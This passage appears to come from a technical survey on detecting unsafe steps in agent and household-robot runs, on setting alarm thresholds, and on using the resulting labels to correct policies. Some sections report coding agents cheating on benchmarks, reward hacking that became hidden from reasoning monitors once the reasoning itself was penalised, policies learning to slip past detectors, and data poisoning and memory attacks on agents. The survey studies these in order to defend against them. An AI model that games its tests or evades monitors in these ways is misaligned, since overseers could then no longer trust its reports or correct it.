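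Lin and colleagues instead count early alarms as successes, measuring how often a guard intervenes strictly before the first hazardous step. The text patterns would do well by this measure. A warning before the mug tips is useful if there is already some sign of danger, but a detector that fires at almost everything will also fire early. An early-warning score therefore means little without the false-alarm rate on safe runs.

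The last detector in the table is a cascade, which reduces the number of judge calls by sending the judge only the steps that the patterns leave in doubt. The patterns gave each step a confidence score. A score of 0.80 or more marked the step as unsafe, 0.40 or less marked it as safe, and the judge reviewed the rest, about 26% of steps. The judge could not correct the patterns where they were confidently wrong, so many false alarms on ordinary code and some misses remained. The cascade also caught fewer unsafe runs than the patterns alone. The patterns had probably caught some unsafe runs only through false alarms on harmless steps, which the judge then removed.

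The cascade costs about 22 cents less per thousand steps than the judge, but that saving does not justify its extra false alarms if people have to check them. For 10,000 safe runs of 13 steps each, the judge would cost $39 and the cascade $10. But the cascade would raise about 3,900 more false alarms, which would take 130 hours to review at two minutes each.

Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors in general are unsuited to live oversight, which goes further than their evidence. They tested particular rules, and a rule in temporal logic, unlike a text pattern, can check whether an approval came before a refund. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a safety layer for agents' actions, reports that a judge alone does not beat rules on familiar kinds of case. Felicia and colleagues also used artificial runs, which GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote with instructions to go wrong at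 a chosen step. These runs are tidier than real logs.

The false-alarm rates also depended heavily on the test set. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the patterns flagged only 18.6% of safe runs and the judge flagged 36.4%, while the judge's recall fell to 62%. Felicia and colleagues explain that those safe runs were easy for the patterns because they had used the same templates to develop them. That does not explain why the judge did so much worse. The judge still led on timing, with 59% against 26%.

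Three security engineers also reviewed 100 unsafe runs step by step, and their consensus was in time for 92% of them. The paper compares this with the judge's 89%. But the engineers' runs appear to have come from the larger set, where the judge was in time for only 59%, so the engineers probably did clearly better than the judge. They reviewed no safe runs, so their false-alarm rate is unknown.

StepShield left anomaly detectors for later work, and the partial comparisons in other papers do not settle how they rank. Advani cites F1 scores of up to 0.95 for language-model judges, only slightly above Trajectory Guard's best, but the judges take 556 to 734 milliseconds, at least 17 times as long as Trajectory Guard. *TraceAegis* (2025), whose detector learns from normal runs, reports better F1 and accuracy than general language models. But it used its own benchmark, and designers may choose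 a test that suits their detector.

*StepGuard* (2026) shows why a judge needs a separate test on single steps before it labels them. AgentDoG, one of the safety models in its comparison, did better than the general model it was built from when judging whole runs, but worse when judging single steps.

### When unsafe runs are rare

Half of the runs in StepShield's main test were unsafe, but in ordinary use the share should be far lower. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then:

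precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

At a base rate of 8.1%, the judge's precision is 0.954 × 0.081 / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919), or about 60%. At 0.1% it is under 2%. The next table adds a second judge from the same test, OpenAI's o4-mini, which caught 88% of unsafe runs and flagged 0.9% of safe ones:

| Share of runs that are unsafe | Precision, text patterns | Precision, GPT-4.1-mini | Precision, o4-mini |
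|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 8.1% | 9% | 60% | 90% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9% |

When unsafe runs are rare, a low false-alarm rate improves precision far more than a few extra percentage points of recall. But a low false-alarm rate is hard to establish. o4-mini's estimated rate is based on one false alarm in 108 safe runs, so the true rate could be several times higher. And if GPT-4.1-mini's results on the larger set are more typical, its precision at a base rate of 8.1% would be 13% rather than 60%.

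The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised AI agents on company computers, a security analyst who checks a false alarm loses a few minutes. But if the alarm interrupts the user, a detector that fires whenever somebody builds a program would lose users' trust within a day.

A company might have 10,000 recorded runs from its household robots, 100 of them unsafe. If its detector has a recall of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags 75 unsafe runs and 495 safe ones. Reviewing these 570 alarms at two minutes each takes 19 hours, while watching every run would take 333. In the cost formula that Saunders and colleagues use, the detector cuts ρ, the number of runs a person must judge to find one unsafe run, from 100 to 7.6. The review is well worth doing even though only 13% of the alarms are correct.

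The review can't show how many unsafe runs the detector missed. Suppose the company also checks a random 300 of the 9,430 unflagged runs and finds nothing wrong. At 95% confidence, up to 1% of the unflagged runs (about 94) could still be unsafe, so the detector's recall could be as low as 44%. In this example the detector missed 25 unsafe runs, and a sample of 300 would include none of them about 45% of the time. A clean sample of 3,000 would reduce that upper limit to about nine runs, but checking it would take 100 hours.

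OpenAI's monitoring system has the same problem, since it shows people only the interactions that appear problematic. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the system misses in open-ended use.

### Sorting alarms for review

Reviewers who cannot read every alarm have to decide which to read first. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied 510 alarms from four combinations of a safety monitor and a set of agent runs. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false, depending on the combination. About half the runs in ATBench, one of the two sets, are unsafe. Unsafe runs are rarer in ordinary use, so the same error rates would produce a larger share of false alarms there.

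Their method ranks alarms by how likely they are to be false. For each combination, it learns from 40 runs that are known to be safe and raised no alarm, and from a set of unlabelled alarms. Researchers call this positive-unlabelled learning, because the program has confirmed examples of only one class. This is difficult here because the monitor accepted the 40 safe runs but rejected the safe runs behind the false alarms, so the two groups may look different. For example, a robot's accepted runs might mostly involve empty mugs, while its false alarms mostly involve full mugs that it carried carefully.

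To narrow this gap, the method shifts the features of the accepted runs towards the boundary between accepted runs and alarms. It also gives less weight to alarms that look plausibly safe, rather than treating every alarm as an example of danger. Models with different random starting points rank the alarms differently, so the method trains three, takes each alarm's median rank, and trains one final model to reproduce the resulting order. It then adjusts the order according to how the alarms relate to one another and to groups of known safe runs.

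Yan and colleagues compared the result with the monitors' own risk scores and with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, that judged each run afresh. Their figures for false alarms found are below, with the number that a random order would be expected to find:

| Alarms reviewed | Random order | Monitor's own score | Language-model judge | Yan and colleagues' method |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 27 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
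| 52 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| 104 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 65.0 |

The monitors' own scores ranked alarms no better than a random order, so raising the threshold would have removed real alarms about as fast as false ones. The new method was right for about 84% of the first 27 alarms on its list. For the next 77 it was right about 55% of the time, not far above the 47% expected by chance, so most of its advantage is at the top of the list.

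The ranking suits an engineer who wants examples of a monitor's mistakes, but someone looking for dangerous runs should start from the other end of the ranking. Reviewing the first 27 alarms removes fewer than a tenth of the 239 false ones. About four of those 27 were real, so Yan and colleagues leave every alarm in force until a person has checked it.

### One detector at two thresholds

Moving a threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Automata from Agent Traces*, although their labels mark task failure rather than danger. They turn recorded runs into an automaton, a map of which kinds of action (such as searching, editing and running code) follow which. One of their monitors uses the automaton to calculate how much an agent is looping, called the cycle rate, and flags a run if the rate passes a threshold.

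One monitor was tested on a coding agent that failed 84.3% of its tasks. With a threshold of 0.750, it had a recall of 85.2% and a precision of 86.4%. With a threshold of 0.957, recall fell to 11.3% and precision rose to 100%. In 1,000 such runs, the lower threshold would flag 718 of the 843 failures and 113 of the 157 successes. The higher one would flag 95 failures and no successes.

Cho and colleagues recommend the lower threshold for alerting a person and the higher one for automatic action, such as resetting the agent. But at the lower threshold, the person would have to check 831 of the 1,000 runs, and picking runs at random would give a precision of 84.3%. The false-alarm rate is about 72%, but precision is still high because most runs failed. If only 1% of runs failed, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 1%. The higher threshold had perfect precision,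 but the test contained only about 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as nearly 5%.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a run is unsafe, *M* the cost of missing an unsafe run and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the run is worthwhile if the expected cost of staying silent is greater:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

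If stopping a robot needlessly wastes one minute of its owner's time and a ruined laptop is as bad as losing 999 minutes, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a spill is above 0.1%. The threshold for an automatic training label would be 50% if a wrong mark does as much damage as a missing one. A conformal threshold, by contrast, depends only on the false-alarm rate the engineer will tolerate. An anomaly score is not a probability, so the engineer has to review some runs at each level of the score to learn how often they are unsafe.

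### Requiring one alarm or two

With two detectors, the engineer can flag a run if either raises an alarm, or only if both do. Suppose the company's rules catch 50 of its 100 unsafe runs and flag 1% of the safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent of the first detector's. Accepting either alarm would catch about 88 unsafe runs, with 589 false alarms. Requiring both would catch 38, with about five false alarms. The first option suits a person choosing runs to review, and the second suits automatic labels for training. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* recommends accepting either alarm when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment.

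Combining two detectors helps little if they miss the same failures. Agia therefore assigns each detector the failures that the other leaves out. STAC detects erratic behaviour, and the video model detects robots that behave consistently but make no progress.

Sometimes both detectors lack the information needed to tell two cases apart. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes an AI agent and an ordinary program that run the same script in the same way and differ only in the remote service they contact. Detectors that examine only behaviour must flag both or neither, however many are combined. A rule that also checks the service's address flags only the agent.

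*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a different system from the safety layer of the same name, combines rules with a language-model judge and keeps the more severe verdict, so the judge can add an alarm but never remove one. If the judge is unavailable, the system sends the action to a person instead of letting it go ahead. However, the judge reviews only actions for which the rules give a warning or request a review, so it cannot catch an unsafe action that the rules allow, a limitation shared by StepShield's cascade.

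A program can also combine rules with anomaly detection by deriving the rules from normal runs. *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns from harmless runs which tools an agent may use, with what inputs and in what order. It caught 18 of 20 violations in tests of two applications. Half of its false alarms came from unusually long inputs or slow processing, and the rest came from harmless sequences of actions that were missing from its examples. Its alarms are easier to explain than an anomaly score, but it can still flag permitted behaviour because it is unfamiliar.

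### A workflow for labelling

The company can first apply its rules to all 10,000 runs, since this costs almost nothing. Reviewers then check a sample of each rule's alarms. Each confirmed violation becomes a label that records the onset step and the reason.

Anomaly scores then help decide which of the other runs people should watch. *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Safe Exploration through Anomaly Prediction and Intervention* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. An anomaly detector picks out unusual demonstrations, and a person sorts them into correct and erroneous. The correct ones train the driving policy, and the erroneous ones help train a predictor of future faults.

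In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) measured how much time such a selection can save. Their program looks for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others, for example in a new model's runs than in those of older models. A language model summarises each action without the details of the task, a second model converts the summaries to points on a map, and the program highlights areas where one group's points are unusually dense. A person then reads examples from those areas.

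In three tests on coding agents, the person reached the first confirmed case of cheating after an average of one, four and three actions, compared with six, 91 and 29 in a random order. In one newly discovered case, agents taking a programming test called Commit0 were finding the answers in the project's saved history. After the organisers removed the answers, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Zhong and colleagues showed the same trick on another test to a language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which rated the action as routine until they told it about the problem.

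The comparison is much less useful when every group misbehaves equally often, and it may miss something that happens only once. If all the company's robots leave hot tea within a toddler's reach, no group stands out. The reviewers therefore also need a random sample of runs that neither the rules nor the anomaly scores selected. They should record its results separately, since including runs that people watched because they looked odd would distort the estimate of how common unsafe behaviour is overall.

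Suppose a reviewer confirms that a robot has draped a damp towel over a heater. The engineer can now write a rule, but one case gives little idea of how broad it should be. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes ADÉ, a language-model system that wrote email-security rules from a single malicious message chosen by an expert. Its rules covered a narrower range of messages than the human-written ones. A rule against damp towels on heaters would also be too narrow, since a dry jumper is at least as likely to catch fire. The rule should cover fabric on a heat source.

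The engineer then tests the rule on near misses, such as a towel on a rail or a metal pan on the heater, and applies it to all the stored runs. Any older cases it finds are ones the anomaly detector and the reviewers missed. These should also be removed from the normal data before anyone refits the detector.

The engineer can also add confirmed cases to a language-model judge's instructions, though this doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several judges. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36.3% to 43.7%, but the recall of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, fell from 86.0% to 58.0%. GPT-5.4-mini may have detected mainly cheating that resembled the examples and missed other kinds. The engineer should therefore test the judge with and without new examples before adopting them.

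## Correcting the system with the labels

Once a reviewer has confirmed that draping a towel over a heater is unsafe, an engineer can train the robot's policy to stop doing it. A bare verdict of "unsafe" is rarely enough for this, because each training method needs something more from the label. For the thirty-step run in which the robot leaves the tap running, four common methods would need the following:

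| Method | What it needs | Example from the tap run |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning | A cost for each step | 0 up to step 9, then 1 at step 10, where the robot turns away |
| Imitation | A safe action to copy | Closing the tap at step 10 |
| Preference training | A safe and an unsafe action from the same situation | Closing the tap at step 10, compared with turning away |
| Unlearning | Examples to remove and examples to keep | Runs that leave a tap running, and runs that open and close one properly |

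Constrained reinforcement learning tracks danger separately from progress. Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026), in *Safe-RULE*, state its aim in the standard form:

maximise the expected value of Σ γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub>, while keeping the expected value of Σ γ<sup>t</sup> c<sub>t</sub> ≤ κ

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step *t*, c<sub>t</sub> is the cost, κ is the limit, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count slightly less. If each spill costs 1 and κ is 0.1, the robot may spill in about one run in ten. Rules or reviewers can supply the costs, or a program can estimate them from non-preferred trajectories, as SafeMIL does.

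### From a violation to a training pair

Preference training needs two actions from the same situation, but a robot that has turned away from the sink can't return to that exact moment and try something else. SafeBranch uses a simulator, which can return to an earlier moment, to turn a detected violation into a training pair.

In one example from Lee and colleagues, a simulated robot has to clean a dusty electric fan. It turns on the sink, wets a paper towel and proposes to wipe the fan, which is still running. A safety predicate detects the hazard before the robot acts. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI vision-language model, processes the scene and generates advice to turn the fan off first. The simulator restores the situation, and the robot chooses again with this advice in its instructions and turns off the fan.

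The robot then wipes the fan and declares the task finished while the sink is still running. A predicate that checks the final state detects this, and the vision-language model picks the declaration as the step to repair. The simulator goes back to that point, and the robot turns off the sink.

Each repair produces a safe and an unsafe action for the same situation. SafeBranch deletes the advice from the record, because otherwise the robot might learn to act safely only when advised. A language model then discards any pair whose safe action depends on facts found only in the advice, can't be carried out, or leaves the hazard in place. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs.

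The policy first learns to imitate the safe actions and then trains on the pairs. As in PreSa, π is the new policy's probability of an action and π₀ is its probability before this stage:

gain = log(π(safe) / π₀(safe)) − log(π(unsafe) / π₀(unsafe))

loss = −log sigmoid(β × gain)

Suppose the policy starts with a 20% chance of turning off the fan and a 60% chance of wiping it while it runs. The gain is then 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training reverses the two probabilities, the gain rises to 2.2 and, with the paper's β of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.59. Both actions start from the same situation, so training can reduce the loss only by changing what the policy does there.

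Lee and colleagues trained on 475 pairs and tested the policy on 32 other household tasks. They also tried it in scenes with an extra object and on tasks with an unfamiliar target object. "Safe success" means completing the task without breaking a safety condition:

| Training | Task success | Safe success | Safe success, extra object | Safe success, unfamiliar target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 65.6% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
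| Imitation | 59.4% | 21.9% | 34.7% | 43.4% |
| Preferences between whole runs | 65.6% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Preferences between whole successful runs | 59.4% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.3% |
| SafeBranch pairs | 59.4% | 28.1% | 35.5% | 46.9% |

Two whole runs differ in many ways besides the unsafe step, so a policy can satisfy the preference by changing actions unrelated to safety. In one task, the robot had to wipe a dirty plate, put a peach on it and close the fridge. The policy trained on whole runs put the peach on the dirty plate and declared the task finished. The policy trained by imitation wiped the plate but then kept placing the peach. The policy trained on SafeBranch pairs did the task correctly.

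SafeBranch's 28.1% on the 32 main tasks is nine safe successes, compared with seven for imitation and none for preferences between whole runs. Its lead over imitation could easily be luck, though its lead over whole-run preferences is unlikely to be. Lee and colleagues reported only one training run per method and used the same 32 tasks to choose which saved version of each policy to test.

Imitation also used the 475 pairs, so it learned from the steps that the vision-language model had located. The results therefore suggest that locating the faulty step matters a great deal and that showing the policy the rejected action adds a little. They don't fully separate the value of locating the step from the value of having a good replacement action, because SafeBranch supplies both.

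The corrected robot completed 19 of the 32 tasks but still broke a safety condition in ten of those, nearly always by leaving a hazard behind at the end. SafeBranch also depends on rewinding the simulator, and real-world actions can't be rewound. For real robots, Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could intercept an unsafe action before it happens and pair it with a safe one. A record of live blocking already contains such pairs if it includes the replacement action.

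### Rewriting the failed run

*AgentDoG2* corrects language-model agents by rewriting their unsafe runs, without rewinding anything. Its developers attack an agent during long tasks, for example by planting misleading information in its memory, and collect the runs in which the attack succeeds. One language model finds the point where the agent could have avoided the unsafe decision. A second model keeps the run up to that point and writes a safer continuation. If the agent changed a customer's record without permission, in the new version it might ask for permission and then finish the job.

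The demonstration keeps the misleading information because the agent has to learn what to do after encountering it. A third model rejects continuations that are unsafe, that are inconsistent with what came before, or that needlessly refuse the task. But nobody executes the new actions, so a demonstration may depend on a response the real software would never give.

The developers applied this to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, and also changed the software that carries out its actions. In tests without a separate guard watching the agent, the success rate of their attacks fell from 65.84% to 28.04%. The agent's accuracy on an ordinary tool-use test also fell, from 75.34% to 66.72%. A second round reduced attack success by another 2.4 percentage points and accuracy by another 1.6. The paper describes the full system as preserving usefulness, which somewhat overstates the result given the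 loss in accuracy. The figures also don't show how much of the drop in attack success or accuracy came from the demonstrations.

The training and test attacks used different scenarios but came from the same attack generator. On AgentLAB, a test by other researchers, attack success fell only from 35.11% to 28.66%, a reduction of about 18%, compared with 57% on the developers' own test. Part of what the agent learned was therefore probably how to resist one style of attack.

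### Removing behaviour the system has learned

Unlearning methods try to remove a behaviour from a trained policy without retraining it from scratch. A simple approach, gradient ascent, updates the policy to increase its loss on the unwanted examples, which makes it worse at reproducing them. This can also make the policy worse at everything else, so the engineer also needs examples of the behaviour to keep.

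Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, start from a request that names an unwanted behaviour, such as picking up a red cup when the instruction says blue. They sort recorded runs into a set that shows the behaviour and a set that shows ordinary skills. A third set contains similar scenes or instructions that the policy must still handle properly. For a robot that pours water on laptops, the third set might include watering a plant beside a laptop. Leaving out several smaller terms, training minimises:

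error on runs to keep − λ × error on runs to remove

The constant λ sets how strongly the method suppresses the unwanted behaviour. The method edits only the parts of the network where a change would affect the unwanted behaviour strongly and other behaviour relatively little. In tests with OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, the edited policy completed 78% of tasks and behaved unsafely in 5% of tests. A policy edited with gradient ascent behaved unsafely at the same rate but completed only 40% of tasks. When Ranjan and Polyzou removed the term that preserves ordinary skills, unsafe behaviour fell to 4% and task success to 64%. Their main results do not give these rates for the unedited policy, so the improvement over the original is unclear.

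Safe-RULE removes the effects of labels that an attacker has falsified. Jiang, Zhu and Kong added dangerous runs to the training data of simulated robots, set the cost of those runs to zero and gave them high rewards. To correct the resulting policy, Safe-RULE changes the estimates of future reward and cost that the policy relies on for each action. For the falsified runs, it pushes the estimated reward down to the level of a poor safe run and the estimated cost above the limit. It continues to train on the other runs as usual.

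The results below are for one training algorithm, BCQ-Lag, when 15% of the data consisted of runs chosen for their high cost:

| Task | Cost before | Cost after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching a goal | 69.0 | 23.9 | 15.8 | 14.6 |
| Driving in a circle | 136.2 | 34.4 | 331.0 | 365.4 |
| Running | 74.2 | 10.1 | 2,898.4 | 1,800.5 |
| Pushing an object | 14.5 | 9.6 | −0.8 | 2.6 |

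The correction reduced the cost on every task, but the running robot's reward fell by more than a third. With another algorithm, correction took about five to nine minutes per task, while retraining on clean data took two to five hours. However, Jiang and colleagues assume somebody has already identified the falsified runs. If a review finds only three-quarters of them, the rest stay among the examples to keep, and the system still learns from them as good behaviour.

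An agent's unwanted behaviour may consist of actions that are harmless individually. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, describe a household agent that learned from a falsified run to start the microwave while putting an alarm clock on a desk. The agent should still be able to use microwaves, so they try to remove the whole trajectory rather than that skill. They place the falsified run among the agent's own attempts at the task and give it a slightly lower reward than the worst attempt.

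Reinforcement learning often judges each attempt against the average of its group. If the agent's four genuine attempts each score 10 and the unwanted one scores 9.9, ordinary scaling gives the genuine attempts +0.5 each and the unwanted one −2. This pushes the agent to repeat the genuine attempts even though none was better than another. Shi and Wang calculate the average from the genuine attempts alone and cap the penalty, which gives each genuine attempt 0 and the unwanted one −0.1. They report that agents stopped reproducing the unwanted trajectories and still completed their tasks.

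This is consistent with the poor results of whole-run preferences in SafeBranch, because stopping an agent from repeating one known sequence is a narrower goal than teaching it to make a safe choice in a new kitchen.

Measures of forgetting can also give a false impression of success. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup, 30 of which taught it to let go in the wrong place and topple the cup. After an edit that steered it towards the correct actions, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 20 of 20 after full retraining. Yet a test for detecting which demonstrations the robot had learned from still identified the 30 perfectly. The edit mostly corrected the unsafe behaviour, but it would fail someone who wanted their data removed. With another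 type of policy, a standard measure of forgetting improved greatly while the robot's actions got no closer to those of a retrained robot. An engineer correcting unsafe behaviour therefore has to check the robot's actions directly.

### How labelling errors affect the corrected system

Correction usually does little for hazards that no label covers. Lee and colleagues adapted SafeBranch to SafetyALFRED, where the robot has to choose the right action when it meets a hazard. Training raised its accuracy on property damage from 3.4% to 42.8%. The method produced no training pairs for spoiled food or for falls and trips. Accuracy stayed at 7.9% on spoiled food and rose only from zero to 7.8% on falls and trips.

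Labelling a dangerous run as safe can do more harm than leaving it out, because the policy may learn to copy it. In one Safe-RULE test of the circling car, falsified runs made up 5% of the data and the car's cost was 88.8. Correcting for those runs reduced the cost to 10.2. With BCQ-Lag, raising the share to 15% increased the uncorrected cost in three of the four tasks, all but the pushing task. These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary mistakes, because Jiang and colleagues chose especially dangerous runs and inflated their rewards. Ordinary mistakes can still matter, however. When Saunders and colleagues corrected mislabelled Road Runner frames, the agent's death rate fell twentyfold.

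False alarms push the policy towards doing less. Suppose a faulty rule marks 5% of safe water deliveries as spills, at a cost of 1 each, and the limit allows an average cost of 0.01 per run. Even a robot that never spills would exceed the limit if it delivered water in every run. It could comply by delivering water in one run out of five and standing still in the others.

Preferences between whole runs have a similar effect, since they also penalise harmless steps. Lee and colleagues observed that policies trained this way often became safe by not pursuing the task. In scenes with an extra object, task success fell from 89.9% to 61.3%, and safe success reached only 11.8%.

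If the onset label is late, training may penalise the wrong action. Suppose the robot tips the mug over the laptop at step 20 and turns it upright at step 21. If the label is on step 21, a policy trained on pairs would learn not to turn the mug upright. SafeBranch's filter would probably reject such a pair, because nothing the robot does at step 21 can undo the spill, but then the spill would produce no training example. A short delay matters less in constrained reinforcement learning, which estimates the total cost that follows each action. If γ is 0.99 and tipping the mug always leads to a cost one step later, the estimate for the tip still includes 99% of that cost.

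A late label can go unnoticed if the test also checks too late. In the fan example, the robot no longer needed the water once the towel was wet, but SafeBranch repaired the run only when the robot tried to end the task. The robot could learn from this pair to leave the water running while it works and turn it off at the end. The benchmark would count that as safe, because it checks the sink only when the task is over.

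Lee and colleagues also trained policies on the pairs left after each stage of filtering. Most of the improvement came after the last stage, which removes near-duplicates from the pairs that passed the language model's check. They attribute the gain to better pairs, but it may come more from removing repetition than from removing wrong labels.

### Training against a detector

Even an accurate detector can become less useful once its alarms are used as penalties in training. The policy can reduce its penalty by behaving more safely or in ways that the detector doesn't catch. If a rule flags a full mug tilted more than 15 degrees above a laptop, the robot may learn to keep the mug upright, or to tilt it 14 degrees and still spill a little water.

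Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in one training run at Google, a penalty meant for a language model's solutions also applied by accident to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The penalty was for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to get a high score without properly doing the task. Written reasoning is useful to monitors because models often mention a shortcut there before taking it.

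Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results of this small run, which was not part of any production model. Wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

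Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26% rise. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at first and about 80 later. A monitor that counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would report 10% fewer shortcuts, while the number it missed would have grown from 11 to 46.

For this reason, Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Engineers can't treat every detector this way, because they need some labels for training, but they can decide in advance which detectors to train with and which to keep for testing. The company with the household robots might train on labels from its rules and have people review the corrected robots' runs. The two kinds of detector should use different evidence where possible. If both rely on the same camera above the counter, neither will catch a robot that learns to spill water outside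 the camera's view.

### Checks after correction

The first check is to run the corrected system again and label the new runs. The old labels describe what the old policy did, and the new policy may be unsafe in different ways. For example, a robot that has learned to turn appliances off might switch off the freezer. Reviewers should watch a random sample of the new runs as well as the flagged ones, and ideally shouldn't know which runs came from the corrected system.

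This check should use at least one detector that wasn't used in training. SafeBranch's main test used new tasks but scored them with the same kind of predicates that supplied the training labels. The rise in safe success therefore shows that the robot broke fewer of the benchmark's rules, but it gives little evidence about hazards those rules don't cover.

The engineer should also test tasks that the robot could do before, especially those closest to the forbidden behaviour. A robot trained not to pour water on laptops should still water the plant on the same desk. An engineer who looks only at the cost figures can miss a loss of ability. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a running robot had a cost of zero and a reward of about −3,000, so it was safe by the chosen measure but useless. After correction, its cost was still low, at 0.4, and its reward had risen to 933.

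*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) recommends checking whether the correction also works on other forms of the same behaviour, and whether it survives further training. It cites several studies in which a few examples were enough to restore knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can also weaken a correction. When Ranjan and Polyzou stored each number in their edited policy in 4 bits, its rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 5% to 8%, while the rate for gradient ascent rose from 5% to 16%. The engineer should therefore test the exact version that will go into people's homes, and repeat the tests after each update.

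Failures found in these checks can become labels for another round of training, which then needs a new test set.
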